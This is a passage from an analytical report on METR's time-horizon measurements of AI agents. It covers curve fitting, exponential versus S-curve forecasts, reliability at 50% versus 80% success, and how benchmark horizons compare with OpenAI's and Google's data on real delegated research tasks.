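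Averaged over many tasks, though, human time predicts AI success well on METR's software suite, and Nguyen and Fithian call the relationship there strong. But METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues later found that human time was a poor predictor on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all such tasks.

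So human time is a usable scale for the software tasks METR tested it on. Marcus and Davis are right that it isn't a universal measure of difficulty, and a phrase like "AI can do five-hour tasks" has little meaning if it doesn't mention software.

### How much a few long tasks can matter

The Decoder's article on Opus 4.5 criticizes METR's test for covering only 14 samples, citing an analysis by Shashwat Goel. The whole suite had 170 tasks at the time, so the number makes sense only as a count of the longer tasks in some range, which determine a leading model's horizon.

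With so few tasks, a small change in results can change a horizon a lot. If 14 tasks of about the same length determine where a model's curve crosses 50%, and β is 0.6, a model that solves 7 of them has a horizon equal to that length. Solving 9 would raise its log-odds by 0.59 and nearly double its horizon. With 31 tasks, solving two more would raise the horizon by about 35%. METR's real calculation also uses the rest of the suite, which dampens the effect, but this sensitivity is why doubling the number of long tasks made such a difference.

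METR needs more tasks. Running the model more often on the same tasks would not help much, because a model that fails a task once usually fails it every time.

A skeptic can add that a developer who knows what the long tasks are about could train for them and so raise its model's horizon with little effort. To prevent this, METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished and tests open-weight models only through providers that agree not to retain the data. A developer can still build practice problems of the same kind, as with the ARC puzzles.

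The worry that companies train for METR's tasks applies mostly to single results. Such training could explain the whole trend only if several competing companies had done it more and more successfully over several years, even as METR changed the task suite.

### What changes when the statistics change

In a March 2026 research note, METR examined how much its results depend on modeling choices. That month it also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

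The fit can give each model its own β or use one β for all of them. In another METR analysis, Barry found that a single β better predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. With a single β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so no model could have an unusually wide gap between the two, as Opus 4.5 did. Part of that gap may therefore have been noise.

Nguyen and Fithian went further by dropping the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They used a flexible curve, f, that all the AI models share:

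log-odds of success = α − β × f(log2(t))

They let the data determine f but required that longer tasks not be easier on average. To guard against overfitting, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. Both versions of their method predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures, though some differences were small relative to their uncertainty.

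The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. In that range, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Several models had horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of them the new estimates fall outside METR's confidence intervals.

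Another result in the same paper is more favorable to the chart. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's published horizons, and did so more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons did. METR's points are therefore probably a good measure of overall ability on its tasks, even where they are a poor guide to the length of task a model can complete. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

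They do warn that the straight line may not continue beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the earlier suite. If 200-hour tasks turn out to be little harder for AI than 30-hour ones, a slight improvement in ability could raise horizons sharply. If they are much harder, horizons could stall while ability keeps rising. METR's new suite extends into this range.

In the November robustness checks, other reasonable choices reportedly shifted horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress at the current pace. That error is large for judging what a particular model can do but small for judging whether horizons are growing quickly. These results support METR's claim that the chart's slope is more trustworthy than any one point. The checks can't detect errors that all the alternatives share,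 such as badly estimated times for the longest tasks.

### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Even a sound measurement of past growth doesn't establish whether that growth will continue. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to predict that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. METR justifies its exponential curve by showing that it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejected an S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing.

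Ge, Bastani and Bastani disputed this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and found that it passed its inflection point, where growth in minutes per month begins to fall, on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

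That comparison is weaker than it looks. The S-curve has three adjustable parameters, one more than the exponential. The measure also counts errors in minutes, so a 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon counts 1,600 times as much as a 10% miss on a 4-minute one, and the last few models determine the result. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives the two misses equal weight. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the curves were fitted to different targets and that the comparison isn't rigorous.

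Later models have exceeded the ceiling of Ge and colleagues' S-curve. A curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in the data they used, so the ceiling must have been below about five hours. The lower end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours, and Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours. Ge and colleagues had said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

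Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats an AI system's time horizon as the product of two abilities, one from basic training and the other from training in step-by-step reasoning. Each ability follows its own S-curve, so when one levels off, the other can keep the horizon rising. They estimate that basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and that reasoning ability would reach its own in June 2026. After that, growth would slow unless developers found a new technique.

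Ge and colleagues support this with a theorem about a product of k S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. At first every factor grows exponentially, so the product also grows exponentially, at a faster rate. The growth rate drops each time a factor levels off, and the product is nearly flat once the last factor has leveled off. An observer partway through would see steady growth and might attribute it to a single law, even though a series of separate inventions produced it.

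METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet, but only a few months had passed since the predicted turning point, and the estimate's interval is wide. Ge and colleagues themselves say that data alone can't rule out either kind of growth.

If E is the value of an exponential and L is the ceiling, the matching S-curve has the value E / (1 + E/L). While E is far below L, the denominator is close to 1, so the two curves almost coincide. The table compares them for a horizon that starts at one hour and initially doubles every four months, with a ceiling of 100 hours.

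| Month | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1.0 hour |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 13.8 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 39 hours |
| 32 | 256 hours | 72 hours |

At month 16 the curves differ by 14%, far less than the uncertainty in any leading model's horizon. Even at month 24, both values would fit inside the interval METR gave for Opus 4.6. By the time the difference is obvious, the S-curve has passed half its ceiling. Earlier data can't locate the ceiling, because ceilings of 100 and 10,000 hours produce nearly the same early points. METR similarly warns that tiny changes in the data can give an S-curve a wildly different ceiling. The absence of slowing so far, which is METR's reason for rejecting the S-curve, is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling exists.

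Some forecasters instead extend the chart by estimating time horizons from scores on a capabilities index. Naam describes a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index has corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of such an index to estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This method avoids the shortage of long tasks, but it assumes that the relationship between index scores and horizons continues beyond the measured range.

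Since the curve can't settle the question, the causes of growth matter more. Developers have been rapidly increasing the computing power they use, and they can't increase spending at that rate forever. If each doubling of computing power produces the same number of horizon doublings, then halving the growth rate of computing power would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2. A model with a 16-hour horizon is about 3.4 doublings short of a working month, so reaching month-long tasks would take about 24 months instead of 12. Part of the recent speed may also be temporary, because developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used a small share of their computing power. Once that share is large, reinforcement learning can grow little faster than total computing power.

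The main argument against such a slowdown is that AI may speed up research. Naam's account of Anthropic includes evidence for both views. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the company's acceleration by October 2026, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. When spending slows, progress could stay fast if METR is right, but the doubling time should lengthen if Imas and Garicano are.

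## What success on half the tasks says about reliable work

A 16-hour time horizon means that an AI agent succeeds only about half the time at work that takes a person 16 hours, as one of the time-horizon study's main authors warned in METR's January 2026 note on limitations. Many readers take it to mean that the agent can work alone for 16 hours. This misreading assumes the fifth premise, that success on test tasks carries over to autonomous work.

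He also explained why a longer horizon doesn't reduce supervision in proportion. If the horizon doubles, an agent may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complex ways, so a person will need longer to fix each failure. Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. None of METR's tasks at the time involved a conversation with a person, so the tests couldn't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do the whole job without a manager's usual feedback.

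### The 50% bar

Marcus objected in May 2026 that 50% success is a low bar. He wrote that reliability has been the key problem with generative AI and that a graph based on only 50% success "does not address reliable performance". He also rejected the claim that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's test. He argued that the model had run out of hard tasks only at the 50% level, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room if the test required 80% or 95% success.

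The usual reply is that the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon. In METR's original data, it doubled every 213 days, compared with 212 days for the 50% horizon. Marcus concedes that the 80% chart has the same general shape at a lower level. METR expects horizons at still higher success rates to follow a similar trend, in which case dependable performance would still arrive, but later. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap is about 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by about 16 months if horizons double every seven months, or by about 8 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

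However, the two trends are not independent evidence, because METR calculates both horizons from one fitted curve. That curve has too few parameters to fit easy and hard tasks separately, so a model that improves on tasks it rarely solves can get a shorter 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on easier tasks. The extension to 99% is largely a guess, because measuring that horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, according to the estimate in METR's note.

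People fail too, so 100% is the wrong standard. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that METR's human baseliners succeeded on nearly all four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour tasks. Many of those failures had causes that don't apply to AI, such as boredom or a pay scheme that encouraged people to give up early. So a 50% score doesn't mean an agent is as reliable as a professional doing their own job.

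### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of success then decays as a radioactive substance does:

success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's half-life, or 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, that failure at any step causes the whole task to fail, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

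To find the task length at which an agent succeeds with probability p, set the formula equal to p and solve for t:

t = h × log2(1/p)

For p = 0.8 this gives 0.32h, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For p = 0.99 it gives 0.0145h, or about 1/69 of the 50% horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet fit this rule fairly well, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Claude Opus 4.5 fit it much less well. Its horizons on METR's original suite were 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A half-life of 4 hours 49 minutes implies about 94% success on 27-minute tasks, but METR's curve gives 80%. That is about three times the failure rate that its results on long tasks would suggest.

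Some of this may be noise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the true value were at the bottom of that range and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be a typical 0.25.

The failure rate may also fall as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton (2026) tested this by adding one parameter, κ, to Ord's formula:

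success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is the half-life model. If κ is below 1, the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every AI model. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted in February 2026 that this result probably refuted his assumption of a constant failure rate. Agents do worse on short tasks than he had thought, and better on very long ones.

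The change doesn't neatly explain Opus 4.5. A κ of about 0.48 would produce its ratio of 0.09. Ord expected an unusually low κ, but the estimate was similar to those for other AI models. He was puzzled and suspected there was too little data.

A κ below 1 also doesn't prove that agents become steadier as they work. The data show only whether each run succeeded or failed, not when something went wrong. If some tasks are much easier than others of the same length, the average failure rate will appear to decline even if the rate within each task is constant, as Ord noted in 2025. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation, because the agent always solved some tasks near its horizon and never solved others. For a company that does one kind of task repeatedly, this is better than a 50% chance on every attempt, because the company can find out which group its task belongs to.

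The choice of curve makes little difference at an 80% success rate but a large one at 99%. The table shows what a 50% horizon of 16 hours implies under the half-life model, METR's logistic curve with β = 0.6, and Hamilton's curve with κ = 0.6.

| Success rate | Half-life | Logistic | Hamilton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.3 hours | 42 minutes |
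| 99% | 14 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 seconds |

The data can't settle which curve is right. Hamilton's fitted better than the logistic for seven language models and worse for seven others. At a 99% success rate, the two curves give time horizons that differ by a factor of about six in the table, though Ord puts the difference at a factor of 20.

Marcus is therefore right that the chart doesn't establish dependable performance, and nobody knows how far the models are from it. But models with longer 50% horizons are more reliable on tasks of a fixed length. On the logistic curve above, a model with GPT-4's four-minute horizon would complete about 9% of one-hour tasks, and a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete about 92%.

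### How test tasks differ from ordinary work

Even 99% success on METR's tasks would not guarantee 99% success in a job. The original study listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in his critique:

- A program scores every task, so the solution has to take a form that a program can check. This leaves less room for judgment.
- The agent never has to coordinate or compete with anyone.
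- Few tasks require it to ration a limited resource.
- A single mistake rarely ruins the attempt.
- The setting usually stays the same unless the agent changes it.

METR's researchers turned these and similar differences into 16 "messiness" factors and scored the longer tasks on them. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result.

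Messiness lowered the models' scores, but Kwa and colleagues found that performance rose at about the same rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. They acknowledge that they could have detected only a large difference in trend. Every task also had an automatic score, so even the messier half was tidy compared with most office work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the current version of the study, they concede that benchmarks like theirs may not be enough to forecast what AI can do in the real world.

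Another difference is that an agent may lack the context a real task requires. Epoch AI asked why AI hadn't taken over email, since most emails take less than an hour to write. An agent can write a fluent reply to a job offer, but it doesn't know whether the recipient wants the job or what the sender and recipient discussed last week.

METR found that contractors, who lacked the maintainers' context, took 5 to 18 times as long as they did on a small set of tasks from METR's own code. The agents' success rates matched their time horizons only when METR measured task length by the contractors' times. If the same ratios held for longer tasks, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to about one to three hours of a maintainer's work.

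### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In its *Research Update* (August 2025), METR also tested whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. This was roughly what we would expect from the model's one-hour horizon, so the tasks were not unusually hard.

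METR's staff then examined one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none ready to use. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the main function wrong. They estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

The sample was tiny, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. Both projects also had unusually strict standards. METR addressed some of these problems in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), published in March. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI had abandoned a month earlier. METR didn't tell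 the maintainers which changes were AI-written.

Maintainers also disagree with one another about good human work. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even then, the automatic scores averaged 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rates. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

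METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Automatic tests | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but the difference in level is large. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimates the overstatement at a factor of about seven.

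It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field when they were released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a slower trend.

Some features of the study made the agents look worse than they might in practice. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. It also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. In a small check, METR found that the tests had rejected valid work on only 1 of 27 issues, but OpenAI's audit had found many faulty tests among the tasks that models often failed. If METR's assumption is wrong more often than its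 check suggests, the true gap is smaller. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so later models may do better.

Both studies are directly relevant to autonomy because they tested whether the work was usable without human intervention. It usually wasn't, even when the code passed. But a change that needs 26 minutes of repair may still save time.

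### Horizons in other fields

METR's main chart covers mostly software, so an agent that is dependable there might be useless in other domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, contest mathematics and science questions clustered at 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months.

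Time horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, and METR put this field about two years behind the others. Part of the problem may have been easy to fix, because 75% of the failures examined on one benchmark were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents also did poorly on a web benchmark that gave them each page's structure, so inaccurate clicks can't explain all of the poor performance.

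Tesla's self-driving software improved far more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes about five and a half years, compared with one year at the latest pace in software. METR measured driving by the average time between failures, a direct measure of reliability. Progress was slowest in the field where METR measured reliability directly. This supports Marcus, though one company's cars are weak evidence about office work.

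METR found exponential or faster growth in every field it could measure, but these were mostly fields that AI is relatively good at. Several benchmarks had no human timings. For some, METR had only an overall score and had to assume the slope of the curve. Benchmark builders may also favor fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were almost entirely absent.

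Later work has found wider differences between fields. METR's January 2026 note gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. It also describes a benchmark of freelance programming jobs where a job's price, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not predict whether the model succeeded. The author said he still didn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that anyone publishing new time horizons also plot how closely human time tracks difficulty for AI, so that readers can see whether the horizon is meaningful in that field.

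### When half is enough

A 50% success rate can be very useful when failures are easy to spot. Suppose an engineer needs 16 hours to make a slow program run faster. Checking an agent's version is quick, because the engineer can run it and the original on the same inputs and compare their outputs and speed. If writing the instructions and checking the result take one hour, and the engineer does the job by hand whenever the agent fails, the engineer spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 16 = 9 hours, which is 7 hours less than without the agent.

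Running the agent several times helps less when it keeps failing the same tasks. Suppose it always solves a third of tasks, never solves another third and has an even chance on the rest, as METR's results for GPT-5 roughly suggest. Three attempts would then produce at least one success on 62.5% of tasks, compared with 87.5% if every attempt had an independent, even chance of success.

The calculation changes when an error is expensive and hard to notice. Suppose a company needs to change how its payroll software calculates tax. An engineer would take four hours and cost $400, and a mistake that went unnoticed at first would cost $20,000 to fix. If nobody checks the agent's work and the engineer would never make such a mistake, the agent is worth using only if it fails less than 2% of the time. METR similarly says in its note that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98%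 or more.

Review lowers the success rate an agent needs to break even. If a $100 review catches nine errors out of ten, and the engineer redoes the jobs it flags, the agent breaks even at a success rate of about 87%. A model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 74% to 84% of four-hour tasks, depending on which of the three curves is right, so the company would lose money by using it even with review. The break-even rate also depends on how reliable the engineer is. If the engineer would make the same $20,000 mistake 5% of the time, an unreviewed agent would need a success rate of only 93%.

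## How agents perform on real work compared with tests

In September and November 2026, OpenAI published counts of how often the agents its staff use every day finish real assignments without help. Google published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. At both companies, agents are dependable only on far shorter tasks than the time-horizon charts suggest. However, the companies and the time-horizon charts may measure task length differently.

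### OpenAI's count of delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In seven months, agents' success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, but they still failed more than half the time.

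The rates also differ widely between kinds of work. OpenAI gives 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and test environments for models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

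Agents mostly did best at reading something and reporting on it, and worst at writing software that other systems depend on. Yet software is among the fields where benchmark scores are highest, so high scores there don't guarantee success on every kind of programming job.

OpenAI had described its basic method in a report of 6 September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent judged whether each delegated task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. It counted everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

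Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the measured success rate, because results are easier to confirm for clear-cut tasks than for tasks that need judgment. Suppose agents succeed on 46 of 100 tasks with known outcomes, and on 6 of another 30 that nobody could classify. The true rate would be 40%. TechRadar adds that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take substantial work to correct, so a classifier could also count some failures as successes.

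The September report counted tasks as successful even if a person stepped in. More than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one intervention. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, so joining the two series would give a false trend.

### What staff chose to delegate

OpenAI warned that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved, according to iXBT. That could bias the trend in either direction. In September, OpenAI reported that staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Harder assignments would hide some of the improvement. But OpenAI also reported notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the November figures. More of that work would make the improvement look larger than it was.

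Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this bias. Suppose agents complete 70% of the easy tasks in the 2–4 hour group and 10% of the hard ones, and never improve. Their success rate for the group would still rise from 23% to 46% if the share of easy tasks grew from about 22% to 60%. That is a big shift, but agents' working time per researcher grew about elevenfold over the period OpenAI tracked, so staff were probably using them quite differently by the end.

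The rates also cover only tasks that someone thought worth giving to an agent, so a 46% success rate doesn't mean agents could do 46% of a researcher's job. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to iXBT. Some pre-training researchers had developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Anthropic staff gave METR a similar account during the review that found the company's progress had nearly doubled in speed. They said research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, Infobae reports.

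OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A success rate of 35% on 4–8 hour tasks is compatible with that claim only if "can" means "sometimes does" or the system relies heavily on human direction.

### Naam's comparison

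In November 2026, Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used the figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. His argument has five steps:

1. On METR's chart, the 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.
2. Forecasters extend the chart to newer models by converting their ECI scores, at about five points per doubling of the 80% horizon.
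3. On real assignments, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The estimates from index scores are 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly 6 and 9 hours.
4. The tenfold speed advantage that specialists may have over METR's baseliners can't explain gaps of 41 and 33 times.
5. The gap is growing. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

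Naam makes the same comparison with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress. He finds that its original scenario put the length of real tasks agents can complete more than 100 times too high, though the forecasters have since revised it.

A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If real-work horizons doubled every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate of the doubling time on its tests, they would reach the current benchmark estimate in about 18 months. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would soon close even a 100-fold gap, so he also argues that real-work horizons are growing more slowly.

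### The index conversion and the adjustment

Converting index scores into task lengths contributes little to the gap, though it looks like the weakest step. METR had already measured a four-hour time horizon for Mythos Preview at 80% success, so the conversion adds only about one doubling to that for OpenAI and less than one for Google. If their best models were no better than Mythos Preview, the gaps would still be about 15-fold at OpenAI and 27-fold at Google. Part of the remaining gap may exist because staff don't necessarily use the strongest model for every job.

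Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure in the agents' favor, raising the 80% horizon to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable assignments and faults in the agents' tools. This is reasonable because test designers try to remove such problems. For example, METR (2025) built and tested a working development environment for each of 18 tasks from open-source projects before giving them to agents.

But the result is sensitive to the size of the adjustment. If one assignment in ten is impossible, an agent that completes 80% of the others would have a recorded success rate of 72%. Correcting for this would nearly double the 80% horizon if the curve is as steep as OpenAI's October figures imply. Naam says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. He is right that there is a gap, because even doubling the horizon would leave the benchmark estimate more than 16 times too long.

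### Whose working time counts

A larger uncertainty is whose working time defines a task's length. Unlike METR's baseliners, who start without context, an OpenAI researcher who delegates a task usually knows the code, the tools and the purpose of the experiment. If OpenAI's estimates assume that knowledge, a task estimated at 16 minutes might take one of METR's baseliners several hours.

Naam allows for a tenfold difference but treats it as if it had to explain the whole gap. A tenfold difference would explain most of the gap even if it didn't explain all of it. The table shows how much of the gap at 80% success would remain if the 5- to 18-fold difference between METR's contractors and maintainers also applied at OpenAI and Google.

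| Outsider's time compared with insider's | Gap left at OpenAI | Gap left at Google |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 33 times | 41 times |
| 5 times longer | 6.6 times | 8.2 times |
| 10 times longer | 3.3 times | 4.1 times |
| 18 times longer | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |

The correction applies in full only if the companies estimated an insider's time. OpenAI's September report describes the estimate as the time "a human" would take, which could also mean a skilled newcomer. In that case, the gap would stay near 33-fold. The estimates may also be wrong, since nobody had timed people on these assignments.

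Some evidence suggests that AI can estimate reasonably well how long work takes people. In a METR study of attempts to speed up the training of a small language model, Claude Opus 4.6 and two experienced contributors estimated that each 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of human effort. However, this was only one project, and the contributors were estimating from memory. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by timing a few researchers and a few outside contractors on the same sample of delegated tasks.

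### Whether the gap is growing

Google published data for only one period, so the claim that the gap is growing depends on OpenAI's data. The result also depends on the success rate one chooses, as the horizons below show. They follow from the published rates if we assume that OpenAI's tasks lie at the midpoint of each length group on a logarithmic scale, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and that success follows the same type of curve METR uses.

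| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are much less certain, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. The October figure matches Naam's partly by luck, because his includes an upward adjustment. But the calculation shows how Naam can find slow growth in data where success on long tasks more than doubled. The five-month doubling time at 50% success is close to 4.9 months, the upper end of METR's interval for its tests.

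Impossible assignments could explain part of the difference. If 15% of assignments can't succeed, an agent must complete about 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Better models would then solve many more long tasks while the 80% horizon barely moved. Another explanation is that better models still make careless mistakes on short tasks. The distinction matters to an employer who wants to stop checking the work, because clearer instructions could prevent some of the failures caused by impossible assignments, but only more reliable agents could prevent careless mistakes.

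The gap is also smaller at the 50% horizon. That horizon is usually five times the 80% horizon, which would put the benchmark estimate for OpenAI's models at about 44 hours, 20 times the 2.2 hours in the table. If outsiders need ten times as long as insiders, only a twofold gap would remain.

Naam has good evidence that agents do much less dependable work than a literal reading of the charts suggests. His evidence that the gap is widening is weaker, because it comes from four months at one company whose staff were changing what they delegated to agents.

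### METR's costlier and less checkable tasks

METR's update of 20 November partly addressed the gap between tests and real work by adding tasks closer to real research. Kinniment and colleagues reportedly found that models had somewhat lower success rates on costlier and harder-to-verify tasks than on ordinary tasks of the same length, but that time horizons doubled at a similar rate. This is evidence against a rapidly widening gap, at least on the tasks METR could score.

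The lower success rates can explain the rest of the gap only if insider speed explains most of it. On a curve like METR's, with β = 0.6, a 33-fold gap means that a model expected to succeed on 80% of tasks of a given length would succeed on only 16%, which is hard to describe as "somewhat lower". If a tenfold difference in human speed accounts for most of the gap, the remaining 3.3-fold gap corresponds to a drop from 80% to 59%, which is much easier to reconcile with METR's results.

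A similar doubling time on METR's new tasks doesn't show that the trend holds for all hard-to-check work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that this acceleration might not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

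METR found the clearest weakness in judgment. Developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to teach a skill when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. When METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluation designs useful, but they rated those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

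An earlier METR project measured the cost of open-ended work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person does on larger ones.

METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost people about $2,500, mostly for time spent on ideas that didn't work. It gave the models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026.

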